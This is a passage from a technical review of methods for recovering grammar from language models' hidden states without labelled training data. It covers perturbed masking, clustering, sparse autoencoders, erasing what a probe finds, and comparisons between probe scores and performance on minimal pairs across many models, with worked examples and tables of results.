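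One set of perpendicular axes worked about as well for all 16 features together as a separate set for each. Perpendicular axes can therefore match at least the tested linguistic features fairly well. But de Varda and colleagues found these axes by using the features as targets, whereas PCA selects axes by variance and so may not find the same ones.

The researcher must also decide how many components to keep. Nikolaev and Padó inspected five. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) keeps enough components to explain 70% of the variance in every layer, which came to 20 for a small Llama model and 18 for a small Gemma model. In the four-word example, the same rule would keep only the first component and discard the difference between nouns and verbs.

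Finally, someone has to interpret each component. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) uses independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions instead of those with the most variance, and relies partly on descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-4o to interpret 512 components of a Llama model. Both people and models need a vocabulary of categories to name a component. Nikolaev and Padó could describe one end of a component in layer 6 as imperatives because grammarians already had that category. They left other ends unnamed, either because those sentences have nothing in common or because no existing term describes what they share.

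## Other methods that start without grammatical labels

In PCA, sentence length or the first token can easily outweigh grammar. Some other label-free methods measure how much the words of a sentence influence one another inside the model and build a tree from the result. Others sort hidden states into groups or break them down into features. None of these methods trains on the grammatical labels that a standard probe uses, but they all still use linguistic categories at some stage.

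### Perturbed masking

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, proposed a way to get syntax trees from BERT without training a probe. It relies on BERT's ability to fill in blanked-out words. To measure how much "keys" matters for "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", a researcher masks "are" and stores BERT's vector for that position. The researcher then masks "keys" as well and stores the new vector for the position of "are". The distance between the two vectors is the impact of "keys" on "are":

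$$f(x_i, x_j) = \big\lVert H(x \setminus \{x_i\})_i - H(x \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i \big\rVert$$

Here $x \setminus \{x_i\}$ is the sentence with word $i$ masked, and $H(\cdot)_i$ is BERT's vector at position $i$. The impact of "are" on "keys" is computed separately and may be quite different. The impact matrix is a table of these values for every ordered pair of words.

To turn the matrix into a tree, Wu and colleagues treat the impact of word $j$ on word $i$ as a score for $j$ being the head of $i$. A parsing algorithm from 1996, Eisner's algorithm, then finds the tree with the highest total score among those without crossing links. The numbers below are invented, for the sentence "then the commercial ends":

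| Masked word | Impact of "then" | Impact of "the" | Impact of "commercial" | Impact of "ends" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| then | – | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| the | 1 | – | 5 | 6 |
| commercial | 1 | 4 | – | 7 |

With "ends" as the root, the UD tree attaches "the" to "commercial" and the other two words to "ends", for a total of $4 + 5 + 7 = 16$. Attaching all three words to "ends" gives 17, so the algorithm chooses that tree.

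Wu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 English sentences with UD trees. The second column gives the share of words assigned the correct head, and the third gives UUAS, which ignores the direction of each dependency.

| Source of the tree | Correct heads | UUAS |
|---|---|---|
| Each word's head is the next word | 35.0 | 39.9 |
| BERT with random weights | 10.2 | not reported |
| BERT | 41.7 | 52.1 |

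The large gap between trained and random weights shows that the impacts reflect something BERT learned. The gap between BERT and the simple chain is much smaller, and Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the dependencies BERT learned are simple and local.

They argue that the comparison with UD understates the quality of the trees, because some disagreements are syntactically valid. In "It closed on Sunday", their method makes "on" the head of "Sunday", as SUD does. A more lenient score, neutral edge direction, also accepts a word's child or grandparent in the reference tree as its head. On that score BERT rises to 69.6, while the chain reaches only 41.2. But the lenient score also accepts some attachments that no grammar would. For example, attaching "the" to "ends" instead of "commercial" counts as correct, because "ends" is the grandparent of "the" in the reference tree.

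The same matrix can produce phrases instead of dependencies. The researcher splits the sentence where words have high impact on others on the same side and low impact on those across the split, then repeats this within each part. On the Penn Treebank, the resulting phrases had an F1 score of 42.1, against 39.8 for a baseline that always branches to the right. BERT did better than this baseline on noun phrases but worse on verb phrases and clauses. Niu, Lu and colleagues criticise the method for such results in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*.

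Wu and colleagues reply that BERT may have its own "natural" syntax, which need not match a linguist's. To test whether that syntax is useful, they gave BERT's trees to a program that classifies the opinions in reviews. For restaurants, the program was 81.2% accurate with BERT's trees, 81.0% with trees from an ordinary parser, and 81.1% with no tree, only the distance between words in the sentence. For laptops, the figures were 76.0%, 76.1% and 75.2%. These differences are too small to show much about which trees are better.

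Perturbed masking adds no trained parameters and needs no annotated training sentences. Like the structural probe, it returns exactly one tree per sentence, whatever the matrix contains. The impact matrix does not identify the root, so Wu and colleagues took each sentence's root from the UD annotation for the comparison with UD, and did the same for the baselines.

### Where BERT's trees differ from UD

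Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, repeated the experiment and examined the disagreements. He kept 993 of the 1,000 sentences (21,047 tokens), dropping the seven whose word numbering did not match. In BERT's trees, 58% of the tokens had a different head than in UD.

In 35% of these cases, the new head was the word that UD treats as the root of the sentence. He counted about 6,400 tokens headed by that word in UD's trees and about 8,900 in BERT's. A preference for nearby words cannot explain the disagreements, since the average distance between a word and its head was slightly longer in BERT's trees (3.66) than in UD's (3.52).

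Agreement with UD was much lower in embedded clauses than in main clauses:

| Clause | Subjects with a different head | Objects with a different head |
|---|---|---|
| Main clause | 24% | 15% |
| Adverbial clause | 79% | 66% |
| Relative clause | 81% | 78% |
| Complement clause, as in "I think he left" | 92% | 73% |

Words in embedded clauses often attached to the main verb. In "I don't know why I chose her", for example, "why" depends on "know" instead of "chose". Some words in simple noun phrases also attached to the main verb. "New" depends on "put" in "this will put new limits", and "a" depends on "was" in "there was a time". Some generative linguists make determiners the heads of noun phrases, but in their analysis "time" would depend on "a", whereas in BERT's tree both words depend on "was".

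Prepositions were an exception, because many of the differences involving them follow a pattern that linguists recognise. In "plenty of other military hardware", UD attaches "of" to "hardware", while BERT's tree attaches it to "plenty". In "browse at the morning market", BERT's tree attaches "market" to "at". SUD reverses UD's links in the same way, and Buder-Gröndahl accepts that BERT's trees might agree better with SUD. But the reversal was not reliable when the prepositional phrase belonged to an embedded clause, where many of the words again attached to the root. And no common grammar attaches an adjective to the main verb when the adjective describes the verb's object.

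Buder-Gröndahl concludes that BERT's trees mostly lack a coherent linguistic interpretation, and he questions whether human grammar is the right analogy for BERT. He develops the philosophical side of this argument elsewhere.

### Impact and headedness

His conclusion depends on treating impact as a sign of which word is the head. Impact measures how much a word helps BERT predict another, and there are several reasons why the most helpful word might not be the head.

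A subject and its verb each help predict the other. "Keys" helps predict "are" rather than "is", and a verb such as "ate" helps predict that its subject is a person or an animal. Neither effect shows which word depends on the other. Impact can also be low between closely linked words if a third word provides the same information. In "These keys are rusty", masking "these" may have little effect on the prediction of "keys", because "are" still shows that the noun is plural.

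Buder-Gröndahl suggests that the root attracts so many words because it is usually the main verb, which limits both the grammar and the meaning of the words around it. If so, a model trained to fill in blanks would be expected to show this pattern whether or not it also represents the links between adjectives and nouns.

The tree-building step may add to the effect. In his results, the root received a different head in only 3.6% of sentences, and overall accuracy was the same as in the original experiment, which suggests that the algorithm again took the root from UD. Either of two ordinary words with a high impact on each other can become the head, but if one of them is the designated root, only the root can. The root therefore gets dependents that an ordinary word in its place might have lost.

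Other experiments on BERT also suggest that its vectors contain more syntax than the impact trees do. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe reached a UUAS of about 80 on BERT of the same size, though on a different treebank and after training on annotated trees. Structural probes also lose accuracy on links deep in the tree, so the difficulty with embedded clauses is not unique to perturbed masking. But the two methods together give no reason to think BERT fails to distinguish an embedded subject from a main one. Buder-Gröndahl's results show that the strongest influences between words in BERT do not form a UD tree or a tree from any other familiar grammar. A matrix of impacts is not enough to determine whether BERT's representation of syntax is unlike human grammar.

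Trees that researchers build from attention weights have a related problem. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) points out that attention heads capture relations such as coreference as well as syntax. The paper's remedy is substitution. If one word can replace another without changing the sentence's structure, syntactic relations should remain after the swap, while relations that depend on the particular word should change.

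### Subclasses from a yes-or-no question

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, still trained a probe, but without labels such as "subject" and "object". They trained it only to predict whether two words are linked, using subclasses that it formed during training. They call this method latent subclass learning.

The probe has 32 possible subclasses, each with its own weights $w_i$. For a vector $x$ that represents a pair of words, it computes a score $s_i = w_i \cdot x$ for each subclass, and combines the scores into one answer:

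$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Suppose there were only three subclasses, with scores of 2, 0 and −1. The sum of their exponentials would be $7.39 + 1 + 0.37 = 8.76$, and the probability of "yes" would be $8.76/9.76 = 0.90$. The first subclass contributes 84% of the sum, so the pair is assigned to it. Training checks only the "yes" and doesn't specify which subclass the probe should use.

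A probe could therefore put every linked pair in a single subclass. To prevent this, Michael and colleagues added two penalties to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{yes/no}} + \alpha\,\big(\log N - H(\bar{C})\big) + \beta\,\overline{H(C)}$$

$C$ is the probe's distribution over the $N$ subclasses for one example, $\bar{C}$ is the average of these distributions over many examples, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread out. The $\alpha$ penalty is low when the examples as a whole are spread evenly over the subclasses, and the $\beta$ penalty is low when each example clearly belongs to one subclass. With two subclasses, both penalties are zero only if half the examples fall clearly into each. For dependency relations in BERT-large, the penalties raised the effective number of subclasses from 3.5 to 15.0 but lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no question from 94% to 86%.

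Michael and colleagues then compared the subclasses with the annotators' labels, using an F1 score that combines how much of a subclass has a given label with how much of that label falls in the subclass. For names, the probe had learned only to distinguish names and similar expressions from other noun phrases. It produced a clear subclass for people from ELMo's vectors (F1 of 0.81, against 0.48 for BERT) and one for dates from BERT's (0.70, against 0.38 for ELMo). With both models, it also separated small numbers, up to about seven, from larger ones and grouped the small ones with ordinals such as "third", whereas the annotation scheme divides numbers into cardinals and ordinals.

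Agreement was much lower for grammar. The subclasses for dependency relations had an F1 of 0.29 with ELMo and 0.19 with BERT-large, while a probe trained on the full set of labels scored 0.84 in a preliminary test on BERT-large. Still, subjects, objects and other dependents of verbs tended to group together, as did words before a noun, such as determiners and adjectives, and phrases after one. These groups may reflect word order as much as grammar.

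The probe divided semantic roles more finely than the annotators did. The PropBank scheme has the equivalent of about 9 equally common roles in these data, while the probe formed about 19 subclasses with BERT and 22 with ELMo. It mainly split the numbered roles such as Arg0, somewhat as FrameNet does.

A familiar category that appears in this way is stronger evidence than a high score from an ordinary probe, because this probe had no separate labels for people or dates to learn from. Michael and colleagues describe the test as having high specificity but low power, meaning that a category's failure to appear shows little. The method still starts from linguistic categories, because someone must decide which words are linked before the probe can learn to detect links. The subclasses can therefore only divide up links that UD recognises. The penalties favour subclasses of similar size, although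 grammatical relations differ greatly in frequency. In preliminary tests, Michael and colleagues also used agreement with the annotators' labels to set the strength of the penalties.

### Clusters of word vectors

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, object that even a yes-or-no task influences which groups appear. They grouped BERT's hidden states directly. From 250,000 sentences of news, they selected about 210,000 tokens and took their vectors from the smaller BERT. Hierarchical clustering starts with each vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. Under the criterion they used, Ward's, each merge is the one that adds least to the total variance within clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with averages $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$, the cost of a merge is

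$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \bar{a} - \bar{b} \rVert^2$$

so small clusters with similar averages merge first. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer, having judged that this avoided both very large and very small ones.

Three annotators then looked at 279 clusters from the last layer, together with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. They made up labels as they went along and ended with 174, of which 152 concern meaning, 11 spelling and similar surface features, 10 word forms, and only one syntax. Many clusters were very specific. For example, in BERT's vectors, decimal numbers in percentages and those in sums of money formed separate clusters, and places in Germany formed another.

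The single syntactic label is only weak evidence that BERT doesn't represent grammar. Before clustering, Dalvi and colleagues removed closed-class words, such as determiners and prepositions, and any word that occurred more than ten times, so the words most closely tied to grammar could not form clusters. The annotators also saw only clusters from the last layer, where syntax is usually harder to recover than in the middle layers.

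Grammar accounted for a larger share of the clusters in an automatic comparison. Dalvi and colleagues tagged all the words using existing linguistic schemes and counted a cluster as matching a category if at least 90% of its tokens had that category's tag.

| Linguistic scheme | Last-layer clusters that match one of its categories |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech, Penn Treebank | 30% |
| Parts of speech, merged into 9 classes | 50% |
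| Capitalisation | 23% |
| Semantic tags | 10% |
| Detailed syntactic categories (CCG) | 9% |
| Type of phrase | 6% |

Very few clusters of the vectors that enter BERT's first layer matched parts of speech, so the matches in later layers do not come only from grouping similar word forms. However, a cluster of German towns counts as a match for "proper noun" even if its vectors are no closer to those of other proper nouns than to those of verbs. The test therefore shows that clusters rarely mix certain parts of speech, but not that BERT's vectors are organised by part of speech.

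Clustering does not require a task, a tree or a list of categories, but it does require a measure of distance and a chosen number of clusters, which largely determines how specific the clusters are. The annotators can then recognise a cluster only if they can think of what its members have in common. They set aside 36 clusters as not meaningful, though Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may relate words in ways that people do not understand.

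A method can also depend on labels from the start without using a classifier. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) merges neighbouring vectors only if they have the same label and the merged region does not overlap with a region for another label. With UD's 17 parts of speech, BERT's vectors formed exactly 17 clusters, so flat boundaries can separate the classes in those data. The procedure could not have produced fewer clusters, since it never merges words with different labels.

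### Sparse autoencoders

A cluster puts each word in one group, although a word can be plural, a subject and the name of an animal at the same time. Sparse autoencoders allow for such combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a list of feature values $z$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from the list. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the standard form:

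$$z = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

$$L = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The encoder computes the feature values, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state by multiplying each feature's direction by its value and adding the results. The first part of the loss measures the error in the rebuilt hidden state. The second part is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature values, which trains the network to use few features.

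Suppose hidden states have two numbers, and the decoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with a penalty proportional to 2.8. It also equals twice the third direction, with a penalty proportional to 2, so training favours this description, which has one active feature. PCA could not use all three directions, because its directions must be perpendicular.

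A common variant, the top-k autoencoder, keeps only the $k$ highest feature values for each hidden state and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. Neither version uses labels in training, so researchers work out afterwards what the features respond to.

### Parts of speech as groups of features

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for UD's parts of speech in an existing sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, which encodes the hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They mainly studied layer 30. They ran the GUM treebank through both networks and trained a linear probe for each part of speech on the feature values. For each part of speech, they ranked the features by their weight in the probe and selected features from the top until 95% of the words in that class had at least one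 selected feature active.

No part of speech corresponded to a single feature. Coordinating conjunctions such as "and" needed 4, prepositions 16, nouns 34 and adverbs 72. The groups contained 498 different features, 12% of which were in more than one group. A new probe using only these 498 features reached nearly 90% accuracy, about the same as a probe using every feature. When Bondielli and colleagues replaced the 498 with randomly chosen features, accuracy fell to 24%.

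In sentences not used to choose the features, usually at least 95% of the words in a class activated a feature from the right group, but they also activated features from other groups. Bondielli and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the rate at which a class activates its own group by the sum of its rates for all 17 groups. The result would be 1 if the class activated only its own group and 0.06 if it activated every group equally. The average was 0.27. For nouns it was 0.34, so a noun activated about 2.8 groups on average, including its own.

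The overlap between nouns and verbs has a plausible linguistic explanation, since words such as "drink" can be either, but some of the other overlap does not. In short test sentences such as "I saw the cute cat", several features seemed to respond to the pronoun "I". When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of the sentence, the same features responded to "1" instead, so they were marking the first token.

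Bondielli and colleagues warn that the groups for conjunctions and determiners may be small because there are so few such words. Four features could cover "and", "or" and "but" one word at a time, without anything that represents conjunctions as a class. In a control task with random tags, accuracy dropped from 88% to 54%, and they conclude that word identity plays a minor role. But they also found that a probe on the vectors that enter Llama's first layer, which contain no context, was 88% accurate, which suggests that word identity plays a larger role. With the ordinary hidden states at layer 30, accuracy was 92%, so the autoencoder had lost part of what context adds.

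The autoencoder was trained without grammatical labels, but Bondielli and colleagues used UD's tags to choose the features for the groups and to measure how well they work. Like an ordinary probe, their method would have missed any class that UD does not have.

### Features for words in particular positions

Zhang and McCoy tested how much the lack of labels matters by training one autoencoder with labels and another without. They used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs, and defined 159 concepts, each a word in a position, such as "actor as subject" or "chef as object". The supervised autoencoder had one feature per concept, and an extra loss term trained each feature to respond to its own concept. The unsupervised one was a top-k autoencoder.

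They scored a feature by the probability that it is more active in a sentence with its concept than in one without, so guessing gives 50%. Reconstruction is the share of the variance in the hidden states that the autoencoder reproduces. Three of the six models produce a single vector for a sentence, and for the other three Zhang and McCoy used the hidden state of the full stop. The table shows two models of each kind:

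| Model | Reconstruction, unsupervised | Reconstruction, supervised | Feature score, unsupervised | Feature score, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 98.0% | 96.8% | 72.5% | 99.99% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.9% | 96.5% | 80.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.8% | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 99.5% |

In ModernBERT, the unsupervised autoencoder reconstructed the vectors slightly better, but its features matched the concepts much less well. Quite different sets of features can describe the same vectors about equally well, so good reconstruction does not show which features a model has.

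The lower scores do not mean that the unsupervised features describe the model less well, because Zhang and McCoy assigned each feature whichever of the 159 concepts it fitted best. A feature that responded to "actor" in either position would have counted as "actor as subject" or "actor as object", and would have scored badly either way. Labels also influenced the unsupervised results for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, because Zhang and McCoy trained many versions with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched the concepts on a separate set of sentences.

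They also built a third kind of autoencoder from an older theory of how vectors can represent structure, tensor product representations. In this theory, a sentence vector combines a vector $f$ for each word with a vector $r$ for its role:

$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\big(f_{\text{actor}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}} + f_{\text{see}} \otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{chef}} \otimes r_{\text{object}}\big) + b$$

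The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the table of all products between the entries of two vectors, and vec flattens the table into one long vector. The vector for "actor" is the same whether the actor sees or is seen. A standard sparse autoencoder does not connect its features for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" in this way.

Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to each model's vectors and calculated the autoencoder's weights from it. The autoencoder's features scored between 94.9% and 99.98%, close to the scores of the supervised ones. For the models that produce sentence vectors, they also fitted the formula after leaving out all sentences in which certain nouns were subjects and certain others were objects. The formula still reproduced 95% of the variance in sentences with those combinations, compared with 97% for combinations used in the fitting. This is good evidence that the models'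 vectors represent the same noun in partly the same way across different roles, which would not be visible in a list of separate features.

However, the researchers chose the roles themselves and called them subject, verb and object. In every sentence, the subject is the second word, the verb is the fourth and the object is the sixth. A feature for "actor as subject" could therefore equally be a feature for "actor as second word", and distinguishing the two would require sentences with a different word order.

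## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

An autoencoder feature for "actor as subject" or a direction found by a probe may have no effect on the words that a model predicts. Later layers are affected by only some of the directions in a hidden state, and a probe can easily read information in the others that the model doesn't use.

### Information that training did not require

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. Other versions had only singular subjects or only singular objects. They then probed each network's sentence vectors for the property that its training data held constant.

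| Property | Probe accuracy, property varies in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 80–83% | 78–83% |
| Number of the subject | 77–82% | 76–80% |
| Number of the object | 73–76% | 72–75% |

The ranges cover four networks, and guessing would score 50%. The probes could not have memorised the relevant words in the test sentences, because those words were absent from their training data.

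Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. In artificial tasks, they found that probes could detect a property in the networks with accuracy well above chance, even when the property was random noise with respect to the task.

None of these networks was a transformer, and when a property is held constant, training also puts no pressure on the network to remove it. Language models differ because predicting "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" requires some information about number. But finding that a probe can read the number of "keys" from several layers and positions does not show which copy affects the predicted verb.

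### Removing what the probe found

To test a direction, researchers can remove it from the hidden state and see whether the model's predictions change. If $w$ is the weight vector of a linear probe, scaled to length 1, the projection is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

This subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$. The new score $w \cdot h'$ is zero for every word, so the probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural.

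Suppose a left-to-right model has processed "The keys to the cabinet" and its last hidden state is $h = (2, 1)$. A probe for the subject's number has found $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $w \cdot h = 2$, and the projection gives $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The effect on the verb depends on the weights with which the model turns the hidden state into a preference for "are" over "is". The table compares two invented models with the same hidden state:

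| Model | Output weights, "are" minus "is" | Preference before | Preference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 1.2) | 3.0 | 0 |
| B | (1.6, −1.2) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The probe is equally accurate for both models. Model A makes "are" about 20 times as probable as "is" before the projection and has no preference after it. Model B makes "are" about 7 times as probable both before and after, because its output weights are perpendicular to the probe's direction.

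Removing one direction is often not enough, since another may also distinguish singular from plural. Researchers then train a new probe and remove its direction too, repeating this until no linear probe succeeds, as Babazhanova and colleagues did for parts of speech. Each round also removes any other information that lies along the direction, so a drop in performance may be due to general damage. To check for this, researchers can compare the drop with the one caused by removing the same number of random directions.

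If nothing changes, the model may still use the property. A nonlinear function might recover grammatical number from the projected vector, or a later layer might copy it again from the untouched hidden state for "keys".

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's hidden states and measured the effect on word prediction. Their main finding was that high probing accuracy for a property did not mean that BERT used it to predict words. They also applied the method to the claim that BERT's layers follow the classical pipeline, because removing syntax from a layer may not harm word prediction even if a probe can easily read it there. In 2022, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues also distinguished between information that can be recovered and information that the model uses, in a study of grammatical number.

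### How number gets from the noun to the verb

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (November 2026), Solinsky and Pakhomov follow number through a model in more detail. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps in Pythia-70M, a six-layer left-to-right model. They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog ...".

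They first looked for features whose values hardly overlapped between the singular and plural versions. They then tested whether each of these features affected the verb. To measure the model's preference for singular verbs, $B$, they combined the log ratio of the singular to the plural form over 367 verbs, such as "is" and "are", giving more weight to verbs that the model was likely to produce. Finally, they ran the plural sentence with the feature set to its value from the singular sentence, and calculated how far this moved the preference:

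$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{swapped}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

If $B$ is 2 for the singular sentence, −1 for the plural one and 1 after the swap, the strength is $2/3$. The feature then accounts for two thirds of the difference. Solinsky and Pakhomov also made the opposite swap, and repeated the test on the input vectors of two larger models. The table gives the strongest input feature in each, with ranges over three types of sentence:

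| Model | Plural sentence, feature set to singular value | Singular sentence, feature set to plural value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63–0.74 | 0.19–0.26 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.47–1.10 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.33–0.88 | 0.67–0.96 |

Nearly all the input features that affected the verb were active on plural nouns, and only one, in Llama, was active on singular nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that in these models the plural is marked and the singular is the default, as some linguists hold for English. In Pythia, a feature that promotes singular verbs is active unless a plural subject suppresses it.

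Pythia also had up to eight plural features where a grammarian would use one label. One responded mainly to words for people ("women", "farmers"), another to words for concrete objects ("lamps", "trucks"), and a third to words from art, learning and religion ("songs", "saints"). This division may be why adding a single plural feature had little effect in Pythia. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the autoencoder created some of the division by splitting features that belong together.

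They found that information about the subject's number reaches a distant verb by two routes. One goes straight from the subject to the last word before the verb. The other passes through the word after the subject, such as "that", and activates a plural-verb feature. In longer sentences, this feature is active on every word of the relative clause, where it can favour the wrong verb form. After "The lawyers that the minister", for example, the next verb should agree with "minister", but the feature favours a plural. Removing the feature made the model prefer singular verbs more strongly, so it causes part of the interference from nouns like "lawyers".

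The experiment also shows how both reading and intervening can mislead. Some features reliably distinguished plural nouns from singular ones but had no effect on the verb when changed, so they were idle in Ravichander and colleagues' sense. Setting another feature to a high value before the main verb strongly favoured plural verbs, but that feature normally followed the number of the noun inside the relative clause, not the main subject. An intervention can therefore produce the expected behaviour through a feature that the model doesn't normally use for that purpose.

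In one attention head, removing a single feature weakened the link between noun and verb by more than half for 11.0% of the features. Removing a random direction had this effect in 11.6% of cases, so Solinsky and Pakhomov gave up on interpreting those features.

### Tree probes and grammatical performance in 32 models

Another approach is to compare many models. If syntax probes measure information that models use, models with higher probe scores should perform better on tests of grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including left-to-right models and models like BERT.

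Agarwal and colleagues trained three linear syntax probes on UD trees that a parser had produced for the Penn Treebank. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe predicts the distances between words in the tree. The orthogonal structural probe does too, but its matrix can only rotate the vectors and then stretch or shrink each axis. The head word probe learns distances that identify each word's head. They subtracted each word's input vector from its hidden state to reduce the influence of word meaning.

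For grammatical performance they used BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 13 phenomena. One pair is "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Each model then supplied one data point for a linear regression:

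$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the model's accuracy on the minimal pairs and $x$ is its probe's score on the grammatical sentences from those pairs. The table gives the slopes $\beta_1$:

| Minimal pairs | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe | Head word probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.108 | −0.119 | −0.205 |
| Filler–gap dependencies, as in "what she ate" | −0.028 | −0.100 | −0.125 |
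| Anaphor agreement, as in "she saw herself" | 0.165 | 0.173 | not significant |

A slope of 0.133 means that recovering 10 percentage points more of the links goes with only 1.3 points more accuracy on the minimal pairs. For the three syntax probes, only the two slopes for anaphor agreement in the first two columns were statistically significant, even counting phenomena not in the table.

Agarwal and colleagues give those two results little weight. Many models were close to perfect on anaphor agreement, and the score of a control probe unrelated to syntax also predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. They had trained this probe to predict how similar two words are in meaning, using word vectors without context.

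In four difficult sets, they also checked whether the structural probe recovered the single link on which the minimal pair depends, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40 to 60% of the pairs, which is about what chance would produce. For example, if a probe recovered the link half the time and the model independently solved 70% of the pairs, their results would match in $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 50\%$ of cases.

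Finally, Agarwal and colleagues compared probe scores between pairs that a model solved and pairs that it failed. Only 8 of the 67 sets had significantly higher scores for the solved pairs in at least five models. They conclude that probing does not reliably reveal the syntactic knowledge behind a model's performance.

### What the null result could mean

Their results are strong evidence against using a tree probe's score to rank models by grammatical ability, but weaker evidence that the models do not use the information the probe reads. With only 32 models, the comparison could miss a moderate relationship. The overall result for the structural probe corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. The models' overall accuracies were also close together, which leaves little variation to explain.

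UD trees may be the wrong description for many of the tests. They contain nothing about irregular word forms, and they show only indirectly whether a negative word has "ever" in its scope. Even for agreement, a tree is not enough, because UD links "guests" to the verb in the same way whether the verb is "donate" or "donates". To choose between them, a model also needs the information that "guests" is plural.

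Timing is a further problem for left-to-right models, which choose between "donate" and "donates" using the hidden state at "waiter". The structural probe measures the distance between "guests" and "donate" using a hidden state that the model computes only after receiving the verb. The probe may therefore recover a link that formed too late to affect the choice, or miss one that had already affected the state at "waiter". Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for number features on the word before the verb, where they could still affect the choice of verb form.

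The probe may also be at fault. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes often attach a verb to the wrong noun when a sentence has more than one. But other tests show that models usually get agreement right in similar sentences. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that other probes might give different results.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that because probing results do not predict performance, there is no need to ask whether models use the probed information. But every model could depend on that information and still show no correlation, if the differences in accuracy came from something else, such as rare words. Testing whether a model uses the information requires intervening within the model. Tucker and colleagues (2021), whom Agarwal and colleagues cite, erased information identified by probes and found predictable changes in behaviour, but not consistently across models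 and probes.

### Probes for grammaticality

Two studies from 2026 train probes to detect whether a sentence is grammatical, which is much closer to what minimal pairs test. The usual alternative is to compare sentence probabilities, but these also depend on meaning, length and word frequency. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common error and can be much more likely than a long, grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

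Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a very simple probe. They subtracted the average vector for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

The sentence vector $x$ is the last-layer hidden state of the sentence's final punctuation mark. Once the data are centred, the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical if $\theta \cdot x > 0$. Li and Kim computed $\theta$ from examples in linguistics articles and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP with 25 left-to-right models.

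They counted a probe as successful on a set if it did significantly better than a probe with shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. Probes succeeded on 13% of the 67 sets for the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. To compare the probe directly with probabilities, they checked how often it gave the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair the higher score. The probe's result ranged from 13.4 points below the probability method's to 6.9 points above it. The probe's disadvantage shrank with model size, and in some of the larger models the probe did better.

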